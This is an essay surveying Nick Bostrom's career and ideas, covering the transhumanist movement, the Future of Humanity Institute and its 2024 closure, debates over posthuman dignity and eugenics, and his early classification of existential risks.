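# Nick Bostrom: from transhumanism to existential risk and superintelligence

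## Bostrom, the transhumanist movement and the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom (born Niklas Boström, 1973) is a Swedish philosopher who writes about humanity's long-term future and how technology could help or harm it. In the late 1990s he helped organise the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to improve on human biology. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for disasters that would destroy humanity's future. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, became a bestseller.

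Bostrom's enthusiasm for technology and his warnings against it overlap a good deal, both in their dates and in the people involved, though his career at first appears to move from one to the other. Whether he left transhumanism to study risk or came to study risk through transhumanism depends partly on the nature of the movement he joined and the institute he built.

Bostrom took a first degree at Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence, then postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom emailed and met fellow transhumanists in what spare time he had. He was doing research at Yale in 2000 and had moved to Oxford by 2003.

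### Transhumanism, posthumans and uploading

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome basic biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Transhumanists hope that they or their descendants will become posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than any present human. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, mentions some modest means, including genetic testing of embryos, drugs for memory and mood, and anti-ageing medicine, and argues that transhumanism does not depend on anything more radical.

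Uploading, one of the radical proposals, means copying a mind from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processes. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would first scan a particular brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. They would then combine this network with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a supercomputer. If the procedure worked, the mind would exist as software, with its memory and personality intact, and could inhabit a robot body or a virtual reality. Transhumanists disagree about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived.

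In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) thinks that the movement's core argument concerns the mind more than the body, since transhumanists hold that the mind reduces to information. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to think that only brains can have minds, which may help explain why transhumanists took an early interest in intelligent machines.

Writers disagree about whether a transhumanist can also be a pessimist. Max More's definition of transhumanism, the first in the modern sense, includes the study of the "potential dangers" of enhancing technologies. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* argues that More plays down the movement's faith in a good outcome, and that an inquiry that found the dangers greater than the benefits would seem to go against the ideology. Bostrom is an awkward case for this objection because he ranked superintelligence and nanotechnology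 high among the probable causes of a final catastrophe in 2002, yet went on publishing transhumanist essays for years.

### From the Extropians to the World Transhumanist Association

The movement Bostrom joined in the 1990s was small, and its members communicated largely through email lists. More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The Extropians' principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "spontaneous order". The last had a libertarian flavour, and More later replaced it with "open society".

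Bostrom thinks the Extropians' mailing list probably mattered more than their conferences, since many people first came across transhumanist ideas there. He remembers Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and the economist Robin Hanson as among the more thoughtful regulars. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, adds Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became a prominent theorist of the dangers of AI, and describes the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler as an Extropian too. Sandberg and Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute for years, and Hanson was a research associate there, so a fair part of the institute's intellectual circle had formed on the mailing list a decade earlier.

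In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Pearce is a utilitarian who wants to abolish suffering in humans and animals with drugs and eventually genetic engineering. He and Bostrom wanted the association to serve transhumanists of every political persuasion and to make the movement more academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some of its earlier gatherings. The association was loosely organized until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker to organize it better. It then adopted a constitution, and within a few years it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. It is now called Humanity+, as Hughes mentions in a note accompanying his radio interview with Bostrom, *World Transhumanism* (2000).

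The association began with two documents, a short Transhumanist Declaration and a longer Transhumanist FAQ. Bostrom produced the FAQ, but Pearce, More, Sandberg and the disability-rights activist Kathryn Aegis contributed to it, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. He calls it a consensus or near-consensus document that developed themes the movement had until then left implicit. The FAQ is better evidence of what transhumanists could agree on than of what Bostrom believed.

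Transhumanists later revised the Declaration, and the March 2009 version lists reducing existential risks among the movement's urgent priorities, along with preserving life and relieving grave suffering. That wording was written eleven years after the association was founded, so it cannot show what the founders had in mind. A better clue is that Bostrom published his 2002 paper on existential risk in the association's journal, which started as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

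### A pedigree for the movement

Bostrom's history, published in the same journal in April 2005, traces transhumanism back to Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who sought immortality, and to Prometheus and Daedalus, whose stories carry the Greek warning against hubris. He then moves through the alchemists to Pico della Mirandola, who wrote in 1486 that man has no ready-made form and must shape himself.

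Bostrom finds transhumanism's actual roots in the Enlightenment. Condorcet speculated that the human lifespan might have no fixed limit, and La Mettrie argued that a human being is a material mechanism, which implies that people could learn to alter it. Darwin later made it plausible that present-day humanity is an early phase of evolution. Bostrom excludes Nietzsche, an obvious candidate, because he sees the "overman" as an ideal of personal growth for exceptional individuals that had nothing to do with technology. He thinks the movement has at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill. He then traces the movement through the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, science fiction, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to the Extropians and his own association.

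Bostrom treats machine intelligence as one of several "technological genies", along with nanotechnology and uploading. He quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Transhumanists in 2005 disagreed about whether to expect such a sudden change. Bostrom discusses existential risk later in the paper, in a survey of academic work and again in a reply to the movement's critics. In the reply, he calls reducing such risks "a central preoccupation for some transhumanists" and names Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself. In 2005 he treated the study of human extinction as part of transhumanism and evidently saw no conflict between them.

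Bostrom's history is an insider's account and calls for some care. He witnessed the events of the 1990s, so he is probably reliable on who founded what. But he is an interested party. He discusses himself in the third person, cites a dozen of his own works, and co-founded an organization that set out to be more respectable than the Extropians he describes. He made mistakes about earlier periods. In his original 2005 text, the opponents of alchemy follow Thomas Aquinas; in the 2011 reprint, they follow Augustine, and Aquinas is among the defenders. He also originally dated the word "transhumanism" to a 1927 book by the biologist Julian Huxley; the reprint cites one from 1957.

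His omissions matter more than these errors. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), an academic history of transhumanist political thought, begins after the First World War with Haldane and Bernal. It places Bostrom among the writers who describe transhumanism as a post-1945 phenomenon. This is a little unfair, since he discusses both men, but he treats them as forerunners and does not mention their politics. Both were socialists who looked to the Soviet Union as a model. Haldane was also a prominent advocate of eugenics. He criticised mainstream eugenicists for presenting class and racial inequality as biological, yet he still wanted to prevent the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born. Bostrom condemns the eugenics programmes of the period and records some 64,000 forced sterilisations in the United States, but he does not connect any of the movement's forebears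 with eugenic ideas.

Bell and Taillandier also trace transhumanism's drift from socialism to liberalism and from Britain to the United States, as computing and AI joined biology as the technologies in which transhumanists placed their hopes. Their view is close to Bostrom's on one point, that the history of transhumanism helps to explain the politics of today's debates about existential risk. The essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* likewise counts reducing such risk among transhumanist visions of the future.

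### The institute at Oxford

Bostrom got his institute in 2005, the year his history came out, through a gift to Oxford from James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology. Martin gave more than £70 million, the largest gift the university had received up to that time. Bostrom had heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, he also sat beside Martin at a dinner and won him over, but Ough had only second-hand accounts of it. A small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years.

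On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It would study how technology might change human beings and the human condition. Two of its four initial programmes concerned human enhancement, and one concerned the impact of future technologies, including AI. The first programme listed was on global catastrophic risks, and its first question was about the biggest threats to the survival of the species.

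Enhancement nevertheless took up much of the early work. The fullest source here is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), which Sandberg calls neither unbiased nor complete. The first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancement. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord wrote a paper on bias in favour of the status quo in bioethics, and Bostrom and Sandberg produced a technical roadmap for uploading, which they called "whole brain emulation". But Sandberg recalls that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to bring in money. The amount of enhancement research therefore reflects what funders would support as well as what the researchers cared about most. In 2008, the institute also held a conference on global catastrophic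 risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book with that title.

Around 2010, the institute's focus shifted from human enhancement towards catastrophic risk and AI. Sandberg attributes this to the academic debate on enhancement having settled into fixed positions, and to enhancement looking likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risk and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. A programme on the governance of AI followed in 2017 and became the institute's largest team. By 2017, the institute's mission statement included ensuring "a long flourishing future" and no longer mentioned changing human beings.

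Gleiberman gives a less friendly reading in a working paper on effective altruism, the movement for doing good on the basis of evidence and calculation. The paper describes a strategy in which proponents of transhumanism replace optimism with talk of safety while still advocating the same technologies. This may partly explain how existential risk later attracted money and influence. It fits the dates badly as an account of where the idea came from, because Bostrom's paper on existential risk appeared in 2002 and the founders of effective altruism met only in 2009. The institute's members also kept their transhumanist hopes. Sandberg writes that they were generally optimistic that humanity, if it survived, could develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities".

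The new emphasis attracted money. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60 per cent of the institute's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford. The school's direct support ended in 2012 by its own account, but Sandberg counts a further £1.2 million from one of the school's programmes up to 2014. After *Superintelligence*, the foundation Open Philanthropy became the most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

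### The closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Researchers left, and much of the institute's largest grant went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom also spoke of a "pressure to conform", according to *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* in Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper. He told Ough that the faculty was used to filling fixed teaching posts, such as replacing one philosopher of antiquity with another after forty years, whereas his research needed to change direction quickly. Sandberg gave the example of a small grant that the funder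 and the university had already approved. It took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account.

Oxford has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it had decided after such consideration to close the institute, and that it recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says that the university privately cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and denied any connection with a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. In 2023 Oxford had suspended him over the email and then reinstated him. The timing gives the denial some support, since the freeze began more than two years before the email became public.

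Bureaucracy is probably not the whole explanation. The Global Priorities Institute, a comparable body with more conventional academic habits, survived in the same faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of Bostrom's staff, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but complained that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg similarly concedes, "We did not invest enough in university politics". The faculty's side remains largely untold because its chair declined to speak to Ough.

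### The order of the writings

The table sets Bostrom's main works on risk and machine intelligence beside those on transhumanism and enhancement.

| Year | Risk and machine intelligence | Transhumanism and enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | Transhumanist FAQ, first version |
| 2002 | *Existential Risks* | |
| 2003 | *Astronomical Waste* | *Human Genetic Enhancements*; FAQ, version 2.1 |
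| 2005 | *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (with Max Tegmark) | *A History of Transhumanist Thought*; *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*; *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* |
| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited with Milan Ćirković) | *Letter from Utopia*; *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (with Carl Shulman) |
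| 2024 | | *Deep Utopia*, on life after superintelligence has gone well |
| 2026 | A paper on the best time to develop superintelligence | |

Bostrom was already writing about superintelligence when he founded the transhumanist association, and he had published on existential risk before most of his best-known transhumanist essays, including *Transhumanist Values*. In the year he published *Superintelligence*, he was still asking how far parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. When *Deep Utopia* came out, he told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking". He said that describing the dangers of advanced AI had seemed more urgent ten years earlier, and that there was now time to describe its possible benefits.

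## The value of becoming posthuman, and the dispute over dignity

Nobody has ever been posthuman, so transhumanists need some reason to think that it would be worth becoming one. Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, offers an argument that does not depend on knowing what posthuman life is like. In outline:

1. Human beings can think, feel and do only a small part of what is physically possible.
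2. Some of the other possibilities may be extremely valuable.
3. These can be our own values already, even though we cannot yet appreciate them.
4. We therefore ought to develop the technology to explore them, since education and social reform can take us only so far.

Bostrom supports the first premise by comparing us with chimpanzees, which lack the brains to understand human ambitions or philosophy. We may be equally unable to understand posthumans. To support the second, he asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive and healthy. They might be "rigid old grumps", or they might have matured as artists far beyond anything we know. He claims only that we cannot rule out such growth, and that a serious possibility of finding something precious is a reason to look for it.

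An obvious objection to the third premise is that a human has no reason to care about goods that only another kind of creature can enjoy. Bostrom responds with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly and were thinking about them as clearly as you could. A person deaf from birth might value music in this sense. Transhumanists can therefore say that they want to help humans reach ideals that lie outside human biology, and they need not prefer posthumans to humans.

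Lewis's theory makes the third premise coherent but gives us no way to check it. Bostrom grants that we lack the faculties for full acquaintance with posthuman goods. Someone would have to alter you to find out what a fully acquainted version of you would want, and your approval afterwards might simply be an effect of the alteration. The second premise is weak for a different reason. The unexplored possibilities presumably include horrors, so exploring makes sense only if the explorers can recognise a mistake and turn back. Bostrom recommends a careful, incremental approach, which is good advice for one person, but a whole civilisation might not be able to undo a mistake.

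Perhaps for this reason, he attaches three conditions to the project. The first is global security, above all against existential risks. The second is technological progress, because ageing and feeble memories are hard to overcome without advanced tools. The third is wide access, so that ideally everybody gets the chance to become posthuman. Bostrom calls security "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" because humanity cannot become posthuman if it goes extinct. That ranking is striking in a statement of transhumanist values. Security can also conflict with wide access. Wide access favours haste, since people who die before the technology arrives never get their chance, while security may call for delay. Bostrom does not say how long a delay security could justify.

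### Would the posthuman still be me?

Some ways of living may be possible for other beings but not for us, because any being that lived that way would be too different from us to be the same person. Bostrom compares this to the Christian afterlife, where a sceptic may doubt that the people who reach heaven are the people who died, because souls lose many bodily attributes before they enter. He replies that many enhancements would change a person much less. Education can transform someone's mind and leave them the same person. He also thinks that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them, as long as the person keeps most of their memories, activities and feelings.

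This argument is persuasive for a longer life or a better memory, but much less so for the posthumans of Bostrom's first premise, whose concerns we supposedly cannot grasp. The more they differ from us, the less becoming one resembles going to school. Bostrom also argues that people care about things other than their own survival, and might give up parts of themselves so that other parts could flourish. He adds that we may want future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than those of the humans who would otherwise exist. Here he takes an impersonal view, which judges a choice by all the lives that may come to exist, whoever lives them.

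Elsewhere in the same essay he takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by how they affect people who already exist. He imagines someone instantly and painlessly killing the entire human population and replacing it with six billion new people who are very similar but not identical. He says we ought to resist this strongly because six billion people would die against their will: "Human beings are not disposable." For similar reasons, he wants existing humans to have the chance to become posthuman. He objects to merely adding posthumans to the population, and considers it worse to replace us with them.

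Most readers will agree with Bostrom about the six billion, but he has chosen an easy case. The newcomers' lives are no better than the lives they replace, so even someone who cared only about total welfare would see no gain. The case would be harder if the replacements were posthumans with vastly better lives. Bostrom would presumably still object, but he does not explain how he would weigh the wrong of killing against the value of such lives, which he has just said could be extraordinary.

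### Kass, Annas and the two fears

Bostrom's main opponents in these years were the bioconservatives, his label for writers who oppose using technology to modify human nature. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) identifies two fears behind their position: that becoming posthuman would degrade the person who did it, and that posthumans would threaten ordinary humans.

The bioethicist Leon Kass expressed the fear of degradation when he wrote that we owe special respect to our given nature, and that turning a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, just as turning him into a cockroach would. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature is a rich source of murder, rape and racism. He seems right, because anyone who accepts medicine already rejects some of what nature gives and needs a further reason to reject enhancement.

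Kass also predicted that technical mastery over human nature would inevitably bring mediocrity and drug-induced contentment, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and leave man a "contented cow". Bostrom points out that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted their minds, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose. He argues that the best protection against such rulers is to defend each person's freedom to choose. He is right that the outcome is not inevitable, but people could drift into it without a dictator, by freely choosing one pleasant drug after another, and more freedom would not stop them. Bostrom's remedies for people who choose badly are education, persuasion and social reform, and he gives no reason to expect them to be enough.

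George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi wanted the law to treat cloning and inheritable genetic modification as crimes against humanity. They feared that posthumans might see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack them first. Bostrom replies that modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws and institutions keep the peace among them. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but do not. He also expects a continuum of differently enhanced people rather than a clean split into two species.

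The reply works for modest enhancements but badly for posthumans, whom Bostrom defines by their vastly greater capacities, because laws restrain the strong only while everyone else together is stronger. He partly concedes this in a single paragraph about a being capable of taking over the planet alone. He gives superintelligent machines as the most likely example and says that their makers should have to show that launching one would be safer than the alternative. He then sets the scenario aside as science fiction for the time being. He therefore accepts Annas's reasoning about an extreme gap in power and disputes only that enhancing humans would soon produce one.

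### Dignity as status and as excellence

Bostrom complains that people often invoke dignity in place of clear ideas. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, the inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as worthiness or excellence, which people have in different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans could not have both.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that all humans share an essential quality, which he called "Factor X", and that it gives every human being a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He feared that if we gave up this idea, some people might lose the status they now have. Bostrom thinks Fukuyama treats moral recognition as a fixed quantity, which newcomers can gain only if others lose some. But Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, which suggests that the quantity is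 not fixed and that they could extend it again.

That refutes the claim that respecting posthumans must mean respecting others less, but a form of Fukuyama's worry remains. Bostrom says that dignity consists in "what we are and what we have the potential to become" and does not depend on ancestry. If what we are includes our capacities, someone might conclude that beings with greater capacities deserve a higher status, and that infants or people with severe cognitive disabilities deserve a lower one. Species membership may be an arbitrary criterion, but it protects everyone equally. Bostrom needs another basis for equal protection, and he leaves the difficult cases, such as patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, for a separate discussion.

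The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought that genetic choices would give the living a power over later generations, who would be defenceless against it. Bostrom answers that our descendants will have better technology than we do and could undo whatever they disliked. Jürgen Habermas, another German philosopher, feared that people who knew that someone had programmed their hereditary features might feel less free and might no longer relate to others as equals. Bostrom answers that their genes would otherwise have been set by chance, which would leave them no freer, and that health and intelligence tend to widen the range of lives open to a person. He notes that similar warnings in the 1970s about children conceived by in vitro fertilisation proved false. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children musical, nobody would ban it on the grounds that the children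 might one day feel programmed.

The Mozart example does show that his opponents use a double standard. *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*, a post in the religious magazine First Things, makes the natural reply that a child can give up piano lessons and start working on cars, whereas a genetic change is permanent and passes to later generations. Bostrom is confident that future technology will reverse such changes, but this is a guess, and even if he is right, the technology may come too late for a particular child. He also doesn't quite answer Habermas, who was concerned with the relation between the designer and the person designed. Bostrom shows that the child has as many options as before, but she could still resent that her parents picked her talents.

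*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives a procedure for testing the suspicion of a double standard. If someone thinks that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we can ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that our present level is at or near an optimum, and they should explain why, because most possible levels are not optimal. If they can't, we may suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

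The test is useful but has two limits, both of which Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. It considers only consequences, so it does not answer the objection that designing people is wrong in itself. It is also less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. It therefore supports making people somewhat cleverer but is little help in judging whether to make them posthuman.

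### Rubin on a world without limits

In a later essay, *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), Bostrom treated dignity as a kind of excellence and asked whether technology could increase it. He took this notion from the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai and ended by imagining a "Plastic World", whose posthuman inhabitants can remake themselves and their surroundings at will. Charles Rubin replied in *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), published in the same volume by the US President's Council on Bioethics. Rubin argued that Kolnai's view of dignity does not support Bostrom's case. For Kolnai, he wrote, people show dignity in how they bear things they did not choose, "without necessarily assenting" to them, and beings constrained only by limits of their own making would have no such things to bear.

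Rubin is probably right about Kolnai, an anti-utopian who distrusted plans to remake the world through science. That alone does not refute Bostrom, who could use Kolnai's concept without accepting his politics. The argument about constraints also goes too far, because even the inhabitants of Plastic World would still be constrained by one another, the past and the laws of physics.

Rubin's other objection is harder to answer. He notes that Bostrom expects these godlike beings to restrain themselves out of attachment to "quiet values". When kings and conquerors showed mercy, they usually had some outside reason, such as religious duty, a social code or the thought that their luck might turn. Rubin asks what would replace these reasons if the strong had nothing to fear. Annas's argument raised much the same difficulty about institutions, and Bostrom again relies on the powerful being good.

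### *Letter from Utopia* and *Deep Utopia*

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) makes his case for posthuman life through fiction. The narrator is a posthuman who introduces himself to the reader as "one of your possible futures" and adds, "I hope you will become me." He cannot describe his happiness in human words, so he asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life and the thought that came with it, that life could always be like this. He then names three goals: a secure life free of ageing and disease, a larger mind, and greater well-being. He also warns that the pursuit of utopia may bring out the worst in people, and that many a moth has burned "in pursuit of a brighter future".

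In *Transhumanist Values* Bostrom had to argue that a posthuman could be the same person as the human who came before. In the letter he assumes this by making the narrator the reader's possible future self, so the message reads as advice from yourself rather than a request to make way for superior beings. The narrator compares the change to a baby growing into an adult, which is slow and which nobody regrets. He also writes on behalf of artificial persons and the futures of children not yet born, all of whom depend on us to become real. The letter therefore appeals to the interests of possible people as well as to readers' own, and readers may not notice that these are separate appeals.

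Bostrom's letter has an obvious weakness as an argument, because any possible future could send one and he chose which we hear from. A contented cow would also report being very happy. The bioethicist Andy Miah replied with a letter of his own, *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (Miah, 2007), in which he politely thanks posthumanity for its letter and warns that his remarks may reduce its chances of ever existing.

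Bostrom (2024) returns to the subject in *Deep Utopia*, which asks what could give life meaning in a "solved world". He imagines that humanity has developed superintelligence safely and used it well. Human work is then obsolete, human nature is fully malleable, and nobody's efforts serve any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". This problem is close to Rubin's complaint about Plastic World, and Bostrom deserves credit for devoting a book to it. His route to utopia has also changed. The narrator of the letter urges human beings to become master builders and conquer ageing with their own science, whereas in *Deep Utopia* machines have done the building. On his website, Bostrom now says that the Transhumanist FAQ "feels like from another era".

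### The charge of eugenics

Some critics regard the whole programme as a continuation of eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made this argument in a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.) *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states their thesis that much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

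*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, explains how they connect transhumanism to eugenics. They describe a first wave of eugenics, begun by Francis Galton, that encouraged some people to reproduce and prevented others from doing so. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within one generation. Its supporters disown the first wave's prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt them because twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the seven movements share many members, and prominent members make discriminatory remarks and are preoccupied with IQ.

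Torres had already made the case against Bostrom in particular in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023). Torres's main evidence is the 1996 email, which Bostrom wrote as a 23-year-old student in London. He wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear it. He denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. Torres adds that Bostrom and Sandberg repeated in 2017 that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies, and that one of the papers they cited compared racial groups. Torres also cites Bostrom's 2014 paper on embryo selection, which estimated that ten rounds of selection could raise IQ by up to 130 points.

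Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he "completely" repudiates it, calls the slur repulsive, and says the email did not represent his views even then. He leaves the question of whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups to others, saying he has no expertise or particular interest in it. Torres thought he was more worried about publicity than about the harm. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, likewise said the apology read like damage control. Oxford concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

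Torres overreaches in the Truthdig article by saying that the email calls the difference genetic. The passage quoted there mentions only average IQ and gives no cause. The criticism of the apology is stronger, because Bostrom rejects the email as a whole but never plainly says that its central claim was false. He also leaves open whether the difference has a genetic cause, a question many readers expected him to settle.

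Torres's other main piece of evidence is an entry headed "Dysgenic" pressures in Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*. "Dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic", and fear of dysgenic trends once helped to justify forced sterilisation. Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisation may need enough intellectually talented people, and notes that in some places such people seem to have fewer children. Over a long time, humanity might become less intelligent and more fertile. Torres quotes this but leaves out the rest of the entry. There Bostrom says that IQ scores have risen dramatically over the past century, though it is unsettled whether this reflects real gains. He adds that parents will soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, and that natural evolution is far too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. He also rates the entry's whole category, in which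 humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, as much less probable than sudden extinction.

The entry does not mention race or recommend any policy, so it is poor evidence for a eugenic programme. But it does show that Bostrom adopted a eugenicist's worry without commenting on its history. One of his reasons for not worrying is that parents will select their children's genes, which is what his critics object to.

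In *Transhumanist Values*, however, Bostrom calls racism unacceptable and cites the eugenics movement and Soviet totalitarianism as a warning against planning better people collectively. In the dignity paper he says that events have discredited coercive eugenics, and wants individuals to decide for themselves and their families. Both papers long predate the scandal. Ozy Brennan makes a more general reply in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk magazine. Brennan grants that the seven movements share some premises but objects that Torres treats them as one ideology, when plenty of people worry about AI without being transhumanists. That is a fair defence of those people, but it helps Bostrom less, since he is a transhumanist and helped to found the study of existential risk.

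The disagreement depends on whether coercion was what made eugenics wrong. If it was, Bostrom's position avoids that wrong. But Galton's followers also hoped to make desirable traits more common by encouragement, and parents who choose freely could have the same effect if they all wanted similar children. In his apology Bostrom accepts that some bioethicists use "eugenics" broadly enough to cover genetic screening by parents, and he favours wide parental choice, including some enhancements. He says less about the pressure parents would face once most others were making such choices. He writes that, given safe alternatives, it would be "irresponsible" to risk starting a child off with congenitally diminished capacities. A parent who declined the technology could reasonably hear that as blame, and a disabled person could hear it as a judgement on whether someone like them should have been born.

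## Existential risk, and the future it assumes is worth having

In April 2001 Bostrom, then at Yale, spoke at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, about how humanity might end. In a notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered a "beefed-up version" of the talk for comment, and it came out in March 2002 as *Existential Risks*.

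In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace writing about human extinction from Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) to the scientists who warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s, but they date the unified study of existential risk to Bostrom's paper. Earlier writers had mostly examined particular dangers, and they feared extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom asked what could stop humanity from fulfilling its potential, whether or not it caused extinction.

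### Scope, intensity and permanence

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reaches this definition by sorting risks by scope, meaning the size of the group at risk, and intensity, meaning how badly the outcome would affect each member. An outcome is endurable if people can recover from it or learn to cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good.

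| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A disaster can kill a huge number of people without being existential. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A danger can also count as an existential risk even if it later turns out not to have been real. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time, because decisions have to rest on the best estimate available.

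In the journal version, Bostrom explains why such risks need separate treatment. Humanity cannot learn from an existential disaster by trial and error, and its institutions developed in response to smaller disasters. Reducing these risks benefits every country, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. The loss to future generations also multiplies the harm, by a factor that depends on how much we discount their welfare. He worked out that factor the following year.

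### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the potential to become posthuman. In a shriek, humanity becomes posthuman but achieves only an "extremely narrow band" of what is possible and desirable. For instance, one uploaded mind might improve itself so quickly that it takes over the world and remakes it to its own taste. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Competition among digital minds might favour those that devote nothing to play, and perhaps eventually those that are not conscious.

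Bangs are the only category of existential risk that makes sense without the idea of posthumanity. To recognise a risk in any other category, we have to ask whether humanity becomes posthuman and how good the result is. Bostrom explains "posthumanity" in a footnote that cites the Transhumanist FAQ.

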